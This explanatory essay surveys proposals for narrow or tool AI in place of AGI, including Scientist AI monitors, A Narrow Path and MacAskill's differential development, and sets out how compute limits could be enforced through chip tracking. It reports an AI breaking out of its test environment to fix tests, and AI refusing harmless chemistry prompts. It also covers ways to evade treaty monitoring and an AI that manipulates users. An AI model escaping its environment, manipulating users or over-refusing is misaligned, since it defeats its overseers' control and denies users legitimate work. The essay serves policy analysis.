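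He also accepts that cures for many diseases would come later. He argues that humanity should wait because it can still build AGI in twenty or fifty years if that turns out to be worth the risk, whereas a failed attempt might be final. He says "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits, but people who are old or seriously ill now might not live to see them.

### Google Maps and the first tool AI

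Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI as a tool in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the proposal to a 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and the programmer Jaan Tallinn.

Karnofsky's example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he does, but it doesn't try to achieve any goal in the world. It shows the driver a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. The tool then shows the user A, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas the agent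 carries A out.

*Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It might come up with two plans, one to kill all humans and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but someone using a tool could read both and reject the first. This check works only if the user can tell a bad plan from a good one, which is easy here but might be very hard with a 10,000-page design for a new economy.

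Karnofsky's tools could have any level of generality and intelligence. Of Aguirre's three properties, he would remove only autonomy, and he didn't propose banning anything. West (2023) recalls in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* that Karnofsky predicted a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". According to West, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that such a tool would be hard to build and wasn't obviously how people should or would develop AGI. The chatbots of 2023 fitted Karnofsky's picture fairly well, but by late 2026 the leading companies were selling agents, which gives some support to Gwern's view that tools tend to turn into agents.

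### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a broader alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought discussions of AGI relied too much on the idea of a single artificial mind with its own long-term goals. AI companies were in fact building services, such as translation or image recognition, each with a bounded task and resources. Drexler argued that a growing collection of these services could eventually do everything people expected of AGI, including creating new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services.

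Suppose a city wants a new railway line. One service might forecast demand, several others might propose competing routes, and another might look for flaws in each proposal. Officials would choose a route, and further services would design the bridges and the timetable. Each service would stop when it finished its task. A service controlling a tunnelling machine, for example, would have to act as an agent for a while, but no service would have the lasting aim of getting the railway built.

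Drexler applied the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Automated services could propose new model designs, write the code, run tests and compare the results. Each round could speed up the next without any system rewriting itself in pursuit of its own goals. He regarded this as safer than a self-improving agent but not entirely safe, since people could misuse the services or tell them to build a dangerous agent.

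Aguirre cites Drexler's model as one way to build the composite systems he favours. He expects caps on computation to make such systems more attractive, though they may take more engineering than one huge neural network. But Drexler was describing a route to superintelligent abilities, including automated AI research, so an AI industry could follow his design and still cause the runaway progress that Aguirre wants to prevent.

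### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without trying to change it (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part of the system would generate theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions.

The answers would be probabilities, averaged over all the theories that remained plausible. Suppose the system gives a 70% chance to a theory that a new drug works by blocking a virus, and 30% to a theory that earlier trials were flawed. If patients have a 90% chance of recovering under the first theory and 20% under the second, it should answer 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. This should make it less prone to confident mistakes than a system that used only the most likely theory and answered 90%. Current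 chatbots learn to imitate and please people, which Bengio and colleagues see as a source of deception and hidden goals. A Scientist AI would instead treat what people say as evidence to explain.

Gwern warns that an AI that only answers questions might still influence the world through its answers. If training rewards a system for accurate predictions, it could learn to manipulate users into asking easy questions, or to make its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by training the system to estimate the correct probabilities given its data, and never rewarding it for what happens after people hear an answer. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a system as capable as the one they propose.

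They suggest using a Scientist AI to speed up research, including on AI safety, and to supervise AI agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit. The limit would need to be extremely low. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the daily risk would be about 1%, and the risk over a year would be about 97%.

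A Scientist AI isn't narrow, because people could ask it about anything. It isn't AGI in Aguirre's sense either, because it has no autonomy. He would put it in RT-2 with o3, or prohibit it if it exceeded a compute cap. "Tool AI" is a closer description, but this tool might understand the world far better than any person, and its makers also want to attach it to agents. An agent supervised by a Scientist AI could have all three of Aguirre's properties, which would put it in RT-3 even though one of its parts is passive.

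### Delay first, then an international project

Andrea Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal in 2023, returned a year later with a plan that starts with a ban. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with several others, assumes that superintelligence might cause human extinction and asks what would prevent this for at least 20 years. It has three phases:

- In Phase 0, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years.
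- In Phase 1, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret development.
- In Phase 2, researchers work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people can build transformative AI and stay in control of it.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the plan, describes Phase 0 as a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Its laws would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of its environment, and AI whose behaviour has no known bounds. They would also limit how generally capable a system could be. Ordinary narrow AI would mostly remain legal.

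The international institutions in *A Narrow Path* would include a joint laboratory called GUARD. Aguirre says the plan would eventually send all frontier development through a single international body, so it resembles MAGIC. The main difference is that countries would stop first and build together later. Aguirre would endorse the plan, but considers it more centralised than his own proposal and thinks it would need even more political will.

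In the online discussion of the plan, one critic said that the ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors answered that it would apply only to "found systems", which a computer arrives at through mathematical optimisation, and not to code that people write. Another reader pointed out that this definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system today. The exemption for human-written code protects most software but helps AI companies very little.

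Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres wouldn't stop people from finding better algorithms. If the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in Aguirre's image-recognition example applied to frontier models and continued for the plan's twenty years, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 10¹⁹ by the end, which one H100 at full speed could perform in about three hours. A trend in image recognition is a poor guide to frontier AI two decades from now, and a ban would presumably also slow the research. But the calculation helps explain why Miotti and his co-authors want to restrict AI that improves AI, as well as the size of training runs.

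In July 2026, six writers including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had worked together on the scenario AI 2027, called for a shorter delay, with the development of superintelligence spread over many years. Larsen told Axios this would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (*First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo said the extra time would let society prepare and solve more of the problems.

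### Limiting only the most dangerous abilities

MacAskill thinks blanket limits, including those in his own earlier plans, would stop too much useful AI. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he suggests restricting the abilities that create the most risk and speeding up the development of those that help people manage that risk.

He considers automated AI research, including chip design, the most worrying ability, because it could take developers quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that isn't, and could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He would therefore give an international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim at AI that could meaningfully automate AI research or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

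The project could enforce this with permits, much as in Intelsat for AGI, and give them only to trusted companies that accepted oversight and agreed not to pursue the forbidden abilities. Or the law could forbid training such a system and require no permits. MacAskill considers permits more restrictive and a prohibition alone riskier. Since so few companies can afford such large training runs, he thinks the project could audit each model repeatedly during training or place its own supervisors inside the company.

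MacAskill's note argues that the law could restrict AI that does AI research without defining it precisely, just as it punishes financial fraud without defining every form of it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fraudsters normally know that they are deceiving someone, while a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it, as happened with GPT-4. Much of AI research is also ordinary programming, so a better coding assistant is likely to be better at AI research.

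MacAskill would like AI to become superhuman at abilities such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, finding agreements that benefit all sides, and teaching people quickly before it becomes dangerous in other ways. He calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". Governments could encourage them by offering grants or prizes, building the systems themselves, or promising in advance to buy any that met a set standard. He describes these systems as narrow, but forecasting wars and elections takes knowledge of almost everything, so a good forecasting system might be closer to Scientist AI than to AlphaFold.

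This approach has political advantages. Companies outside the project could still do advanced work and profit from it, and countries outside it would have less reason to start rival programmes if they had access to most of the benefits. Some abilities are even worth giving to an adversary. For example, the United States and a rival might both gain if each had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties.

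MacAskill's main technical worry is that someone could retrain a permitted model to do forbidden things. He would accept slightly more of that risk in return for the help useful systems could provide. Assuming MacAskill's threshold is the 10²⁷ FLOP in his draft treaty, Aguirre's rules are stricter about size and treat some hypothetical systems very differently.

| System | Aguirre | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
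| A cancer-screening model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Allowed |
| An agent trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that does AI research as well as experts do | Legal only with prior approval and a very strong safety case | Allowed |
| A Scientist AI trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP that can design better AI | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Only the international project may train it |

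The research agent has the ability that MacAskill fears most, but it is below the threshold, so his monopoly wouldn't cover it. *A Narrow Path* would presumably ban it. MacAskill could lower the threshold as methods improved, but more companies could then afford training runs above it, and the close supervision he proposes depends on there being only a few such companies.

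## Could narrow AI be kept narrow, and would it be enough?

Narrow AI can replace AGI only if developers can keep it narrow and it provides most of what people want from AGI. Keeping it narrow looks feasible for a system like AlphaFold, which has learned only about molecules. It looks much harder for a general model meant only to answer questions, because turning one into an agent takes very little work.

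### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern expects agents to replace tools because they are worth more to their users and because learning to act makes a system more intelligent.

The economic argument starts with Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose an AI system takes five minutes to draft an insurance decision and a clerk takes five minutes to check it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job still takes just over five minutes. To go much faster, the insurer has to stop checking. Share-trading firms stopped having people check each trade long ago, so mistakes can spread before anyone steps in. In 2012, Knight Capital, one of Gwern's examples, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes when its trading software malfunctioned.

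The human check may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. But chess has a clear score, and a mistake can only lose a game. People may want a doctor or an officer to make the final decision, even if the machine is more accurate, because someone has to answer for it.

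Acting also helps a system learn, because the system can choose what to find out next. Suppose a chemist knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants the answer to within one degree. If the chemist uses each result to choose the next temperature, halving the remaining range each time, ten tests are enough. Picking temperatures at random in advance would take roughly a thousand. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had not appeared in those games.

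Gwern adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. But this proof compares the best possible systems and ignores the resources needed to build them, and Gwern accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train. Language models also gained much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without selecting the text themselves, so a developer can get a lot of intelligence from passive training.

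That doesn't guarantee a passive model, though. The people who wrote the text had goals and plans, and a model that predicts their words learns to imitate them. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at playing the part of an agent. A tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if someone asks for the best plan using the available resources, and the AI is the most effective of them, the plan will probably use the AI.

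### What it takes to make an agent

A chatbot takes in text and produces more text. To make it an agent, a programmer writes a fairly simple program around it. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step. This loop continues until the model outputs a message that it has finished.

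*Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) used such a loop to let general models operate Rosetta, an established program for designing proteins. At least 85% of the leading models' actions in Rosetta worked. Companies also train models for agent work, which makes them better at it, but a capable model can do it without that training.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that companies make their AI more agentic because customers want it. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests.

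Agents can now work for days. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 spent eight days building an operating system from an empty folder. In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem for about 88 hours, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages (International Business Times, *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*). People still chose the problem and the number of agents. Both accounts come from the developers, who publicise their successes, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary agent can work before it needs help.

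Businesses are buying systems of this kind for research. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* reports that customers for OpenAI's biology model include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, and that a related plugin connects OpenAI's coding tool to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. Anthropic sells a rival product, Claude Science, that combines more than 60 scientific databases, according to Exame's *Corrida entre DeepMind, Anthropic e Meta vai além dos chatbots* (2026). The customer list is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how much work these companies leave to the AI.

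Of Aguirre's three properties, autonomy is therefore the easiest to add. *Keep the Future Human* concedes in a footnote that trying hard to increase any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. It suggests training models to be bad at planning, or building systems that answer questions but avoid those about what to do. Either would help, but customers would probably prefer a rival model that could plan.

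Restricting a system to a narrow subject is a much firmer barrier. Running AlphaFold in a loop would only produce more protein structures. The barrier fails if a general agent uses AlphaFold as a tool, but then the danger comes from the general agent.

### Can the law hold the line?

Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that the law can change which AI systems are profitable. For example, strict liability can make an unchecked agent cost more than it saves. He doesn't claim that the market will favor tools on its own.

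Suppose a company would save $10 million a year by letting an agent work without checks, but this would add a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $50 billion accident. If victims could prove fault only one time in ten, the company would expect to pay $5 million a year in damages and would remove the checks. If it had to pay regardless of fault, it would expect to pay $50 million a year and would keep the checks, provided it could afford the damages and took the risk seriously.

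Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Regulators still require human pilots on airliners, though Gwern doubts that the pilots make flights safer overall. This suggests that laws can hold back automation for a long time despite such pressure.

A rule that a person must approve every action an AI takes might stay in force while the check became meaningless. It's much harder to tell whether a clerk has read a decision or just clicked "approve" than to check whether an airliner has a pilot. Gwern sees signs that the American military's drone programme is turning its human overseers into rubber stamps. Limits on what a model learns, or on how much computation goes into it, are harder to erode in this way.

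### What specialised systems have achieved

AlphaFold is the best evidence that narrow AI can transform a field. Randolph explains in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that it takes minutes or hours to produce an accurate model of a protein's shape, which might otherwise take months or years of experiments. In 2020 it dominated a blind test in which programs predicted structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released. It has since made more than 200 million predictions, and researchers have used them in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops.

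John Moult, who co-founded the blind test of protein structure prediction, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem. But many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how molecules will bind to the proteins.

DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. According to KultureGeek's *Google DeepMind démantèle l’équipe AlphaFold pour accélérer sur Gemini*, several of the team's scientists moved to genomics, enzyme design and nuclear fusion projects based on Gemini, Google's general model. In the article, DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli says the company's strategy has evolved. Moult says the team was broken up because it had finished its task. Both explanations may be true, but the move suggests that one of the most successful builders of narrow AI now expects more from general models.

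Narrow systems have also sped up the search for materials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that DeepMind's GNoME identified 2.2 million possible crystal structures that looked stable against a database of known materials, of which 381,000 still looked stable in an updated comparison. The paper calls such models "search-space compressors" because they narrow down where scientists need to look. Scientists still have to make a material and test whether it is useful.

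CERN and the French company Mistral signed a statement of intent on 15 October 2026 to develop a Large Physics Model and train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. At present, a chain of specialised algorithms turns detector signals into a record of the particles in each collision. The new model would learn the whole chain, flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. There are no results yet, but the plan shows that a system can become much more general within a field without approaching AGI, since its training would not cover people, money or computers.

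### What general systems have achieved

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents an AI-generated proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they allowed such a breakdown.

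OpenAI released a 165-page proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI's own AI wrote the Lean version, but outsiders can run the check themselves. If it passes, the main remaining question is whether the statement proved in Lean matches the problem the Clay Mathematics Institute set. International Business Times reported two days after the announcement that nobody had independently verified the proof. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) was more confident, though the article also noted a controversy. The institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before considering a prize, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*.

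This was one of several advances that year. The mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) notes in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* that OpenAI obtained the Navier–Stokes proof and several other results with unreleased models. He also describes how Julia Stadlmann worked for two years to improve a record about the gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.

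Mathematics might not need general AI in the long run. A system that could only prove theorems would be narrow, and its work could be checked with Lean, a proof checker. But the system behind the Navier–Stokes proof appears to be a general model, and it isn't clear that a pure theorem prover could have produced it.

Researchers outside the AI companies have tested general models on biology. In *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, Mungall and Joachimiak (2026) gave several models the amino-acid sequences of enzymes and asked whether each enzyme would work. In some sequences they had changed a single amino acid that the enzyme needs for its chemical reaction, and in others they had made the same kind of change where it should not matter. In the controlled version of the test, Fable 5.2 judged all 38 unaltered enzymes and all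 58 harmlessly altered ones active, but only 3 of the 58 damaged ones.

Fable 5.2 and two other models disagreed with a standard database about which amino acid catalyses the reaction in one enzyme, and evidence from related enzymes strongly supports the models' answer. The models also made mistakes, which they stated as confidently as their correct answers. The paper is a preprint, though its prompts and the models' replies are public. Nobody tested the altered enzymes in a laboratory, so the paper measures how well the models read sequences and doesn't report a new biological discovery.

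### Where does a specialised system still lead?

Mungall and Joachimiak did not compare the models with specialised tools, but they cite a benchmark in which 13 general models ranked altered versions of proteins across 276 tasks. The best model beat most specialised predictors that use only the protein's sequence, but lost to the leading one.

General models are probably much further behind in predicting a protein's full shape. For proteins without close relatives among earlier known structures, Fable 5.2 chose the right one of three basic shapes for 76% of positions. Always guessing the most common shape would have been right for 57%. AlphaFold, by contrast, predicts the whole three-dimensional structure. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general language model this ability by letting it call a specialised structure module, but the extra training lowered the model's score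 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%.

In chemistry, the lead depends on how much data there is. *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks* (Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with a range of specialised models. Each model was given 60 molecules with known properties and asked to predict the same properties for others. GPT-6 Astra beat the best specialised chemistry model on five of the six tasks. The table covers three of these and adds an older method, which feeds standard chemical measurements of each molecule into a model built for tables of data. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse.

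| Property | Best chemistry model | Standard measurements plus a table model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | −4.66 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Energy released or absorbed when dissolving in water | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Energy of the lowest empty electron orbital | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A government that restricted general AI would leave chemists with the best of the remaining methods, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Those methods still trail GPT-6 Astra, but by much less. Part of GPT-6 Astra's advantage may also come from memorization, because the test data are public. The general models did surprisingly well even when Ostarkov and colleagues shuffled the example answers, which could mean either that the models remembered the true values or that they ignored the shuffled answers and used their knowledge of chemistry.

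The specialised models catch up when they have more data. On the orbital energies, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.93 with 1,000 examples, and the best chemistry model scored 0.91. With 10,000 examples, a chemistry model reached 0.97. GPT-6 Astra would have trouble with that many, because it reads every example in its prompt and its reasoning gets longer as examples are added. A specialised model also led in all 15 repeats of the sixth task, predicting which molecules block an enzyme called BACE1.

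Comparisons with "science models" can mislead, because many of these are general language models with extra scientific training, so the results reveal little about a system like AlphaFold. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experiments, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-trained ones 25.0%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from that of model size. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports that a very large general model easily beat a specialised biology model trained on the same biological data. *S1-Omni* (2026) reports the opposite across 66 tasks, with a science-trained model ahead of general ones. It attributes this to output stages designed for the strict forms that scientific answers often have to take, such as a molecular graph or a set of coordinates. The developers of Intern-S1-Pro and S1-Omni ran these comparisons themselves.

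Specialised systems also tend to need less computing power. The agents in *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* designed proteins about as well as two specialised models, which needed almost no computing power by comparison.

Narrow AI therefore seems strongest where a field has plenty of data and a well-defined question. General AI does better where data are scarce or the work involves reading papers, choosing a hypothesis and planning an experiment. The two also work well together. For example, a model like GPT-Rosalind can use AlphaFold's predictions. Under Aguirre's plan, scientists would do more of the connecting work themselves.

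### Narrow does not mean harmless

A system that designs medicines can also design poisons, and it doesn't need general intelligence to do so. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had changed their molecule generator to select for toxicity instead of against it. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making a nerve agent takes materials and skills that the software didn't supply.

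Software that finds security flaws has the same problem, because defenders can use it to repair a program and attackers can use it to break in. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, seven automated systems competed to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. They were autonomous but narrow, and like AlphaFold they could not do unrelated tasks such as writing an essay.

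Most systems like these are too small for compute limits to cover. Under Aguirre's tiers, anyone could train a molecule generator, though releasing one might require a safety case.

*Keep the Future Human* explains why wide access matters. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists, pay them and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. An AI tool could supply the same skill to many more people, and it wouldn't need persuading.

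A general model may be safer than a molecule generator in one respect, because it can recognise a dangerous request and refuse, while the generator only maximises a score. But refusals can also block harmless requests. In chemistry tests by Ostarkov and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused some prompts about how well molecules dissolve.

Narrow systems can cause terrible harm, but they are unlikely to cause loss of control. Forgoing AGI would reduce the risk of losing control, but governments would still have to deal with misuse by other means, such as restricting who can download a model or buy the ingredients for a weapon.

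### What would waiting cost?

Supporters of AGI see slower medical progress as the greatest harm of delay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. If he is right, many people whom AGI could have saved would die during a long delay. Aguirre calls the delay to cures "a real cost".

About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, and narrow AI none of them, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million more deaths, equal to about 0.75% of the people alive today. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would have prevented half of all deaths, the cut would have to be more than about 3.75 points. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss would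 make extinction far worse, and other benefits of AGI, such as less poverty.

Advocates of narrow AI argue that their tools could prevent some of the deaths that AGI would prevent. Aguirre would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools and let them try first. Amdahl's law supports his case, because speeding up one part of a process doesn't shorten the rest. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, much of it spent on trials in people. If laboratory discovery took four years out of twelve, an AGI that made it instant would still leave eight. Supporters of AGI can answer that it would also design better and faster trials, but it couldn't make a patient's disease progress faster to test whether a drug prevents that progression.

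Koukoulopoulos gives another reason to think that slower progress loses less than it seems to. Mathematicians benefit more from understanding a theorem's ideas than from just knowing that it has been proved. But unlike Aguirre, he wants publicly funded frontier AI for scientists. The argument is weaker in medicine, where patients benefit from a drug that works even if nobody knows why.

Delay might also help workers. *Keep the Future Human* cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and others in which automating parts of jobs raises both productivity and wages up to a point. Past that point, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse because AI replaces people entirely. Aguirre hopes that stopping before AGI would let productivity grow without wages collapsing, though he still expects many people to lose their jobs.

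He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought language models no larger than GPT-4 and the Claude models of that time could drive 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if people kept refining them. The models of late 2026 can do far more, so stopping now would give up less than stopping then would have. But Aguirre's rules might also restrict the most capable of today's models, which are general agents.

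## How could a limit on everyone else be enforced?

Whether governments give one project a monopoly on AGI or ban it entirely, they need to stop everyone else from building it. Software is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Most enforcement plans therefore involve tracking the chips and checking what their owners do with them.

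*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out such a plan as a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers know how to align superintelligence, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Under the council, a technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

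### Where the limits would be

The draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because many existing models already exceed the limit, the treaty would also cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, so some narrow AI could exceed these limits.

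Forethought's treaty and Aguirre's plan both set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. The table compares the two limits with some known models. DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese model, and gpt-oss-120B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Against a limit of 10²⁴ | Against a limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 2 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 times below | 5 million times below |
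| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 times above | 330 times below |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times above | 200 times below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times above | 50 times below |
| Big models of early 2025 | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 10 to 100 times above | 10 to 100 times below |

The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that growth continued after early 2025, the largest models of late 2026 used between 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The higher limit would roughly freeze training at its current scale, while the lower one would return it to the scale of several years ago.

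### Following the chips

Chip production is the easiest step to watch. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. China's growing chip industry is the main exception. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan wouldn't need to sign the treaty. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its reactors under an agreement with the United States.

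Some of the countries in the supply chain already work together. In November 2026, ten of them, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting the chain, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). But the declaration covers the supply of chips and doesn't limit what anyone does with them.

Even a small leak of chips could matter. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, with as much computing power as 2 million Nvidia H100s. If one in a thousand went missing, whoever had them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, though reaching 10²⁷ would take 16 years.

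Next, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it in a declared facility. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sales records would help authorities find undeclared clusters. Outsiders can already make partial estimates of chip ownership. For example, a tool listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows which companies own the leading chips.

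Records don't help with smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place could reach even the higher limit in about four months. But the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines, the cooling equipment and the heat. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast clusters could work and how easily others could find them, with the times for 10²⁷ added.

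| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How hard is it to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Hard |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Harder still |

A stricter limit is therefore much harder to enforce. Someone with a hundred chips in an ordinary building could break the MIRI limit in four months, but breaking the higher limit that quickly would require a data centre visible from space. The draft treaty gives authorities 120 days to register the smallest clusters, but according to its appendix, this isn't expected until the second year.

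Someone could also split a large training run between many small clusters and connect them over the internet. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for unusual traffic, though a skilled adversary might hide the traffic too. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, points out that a government may refuse to show foreign inspectors its military data centres. The treaty would allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites, which would make military bases the obvious place to cheat, but armed forces probably wouldn't accept it otherwise.

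### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables, which would make large-scale training impractical but still let the chips run finished models for users.

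Another method is to compare a data centre's records with its physical activity. Suppose the operator declares jobs that should keep the chips busy 60% of the time. Inspectors rerun a random sample of those jobs on computers they trust to check that the results match. They also use power meters to check how busy the chips were. If the chips were busy 95% of the time, a large job is missing from the records.

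Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent kinds of check:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

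They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but a determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them. The other three need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Scher and colleagues expect chips with suitable security features to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors can do some of the work in person, since physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). If inspectors still couldn't confirm compliance, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off.

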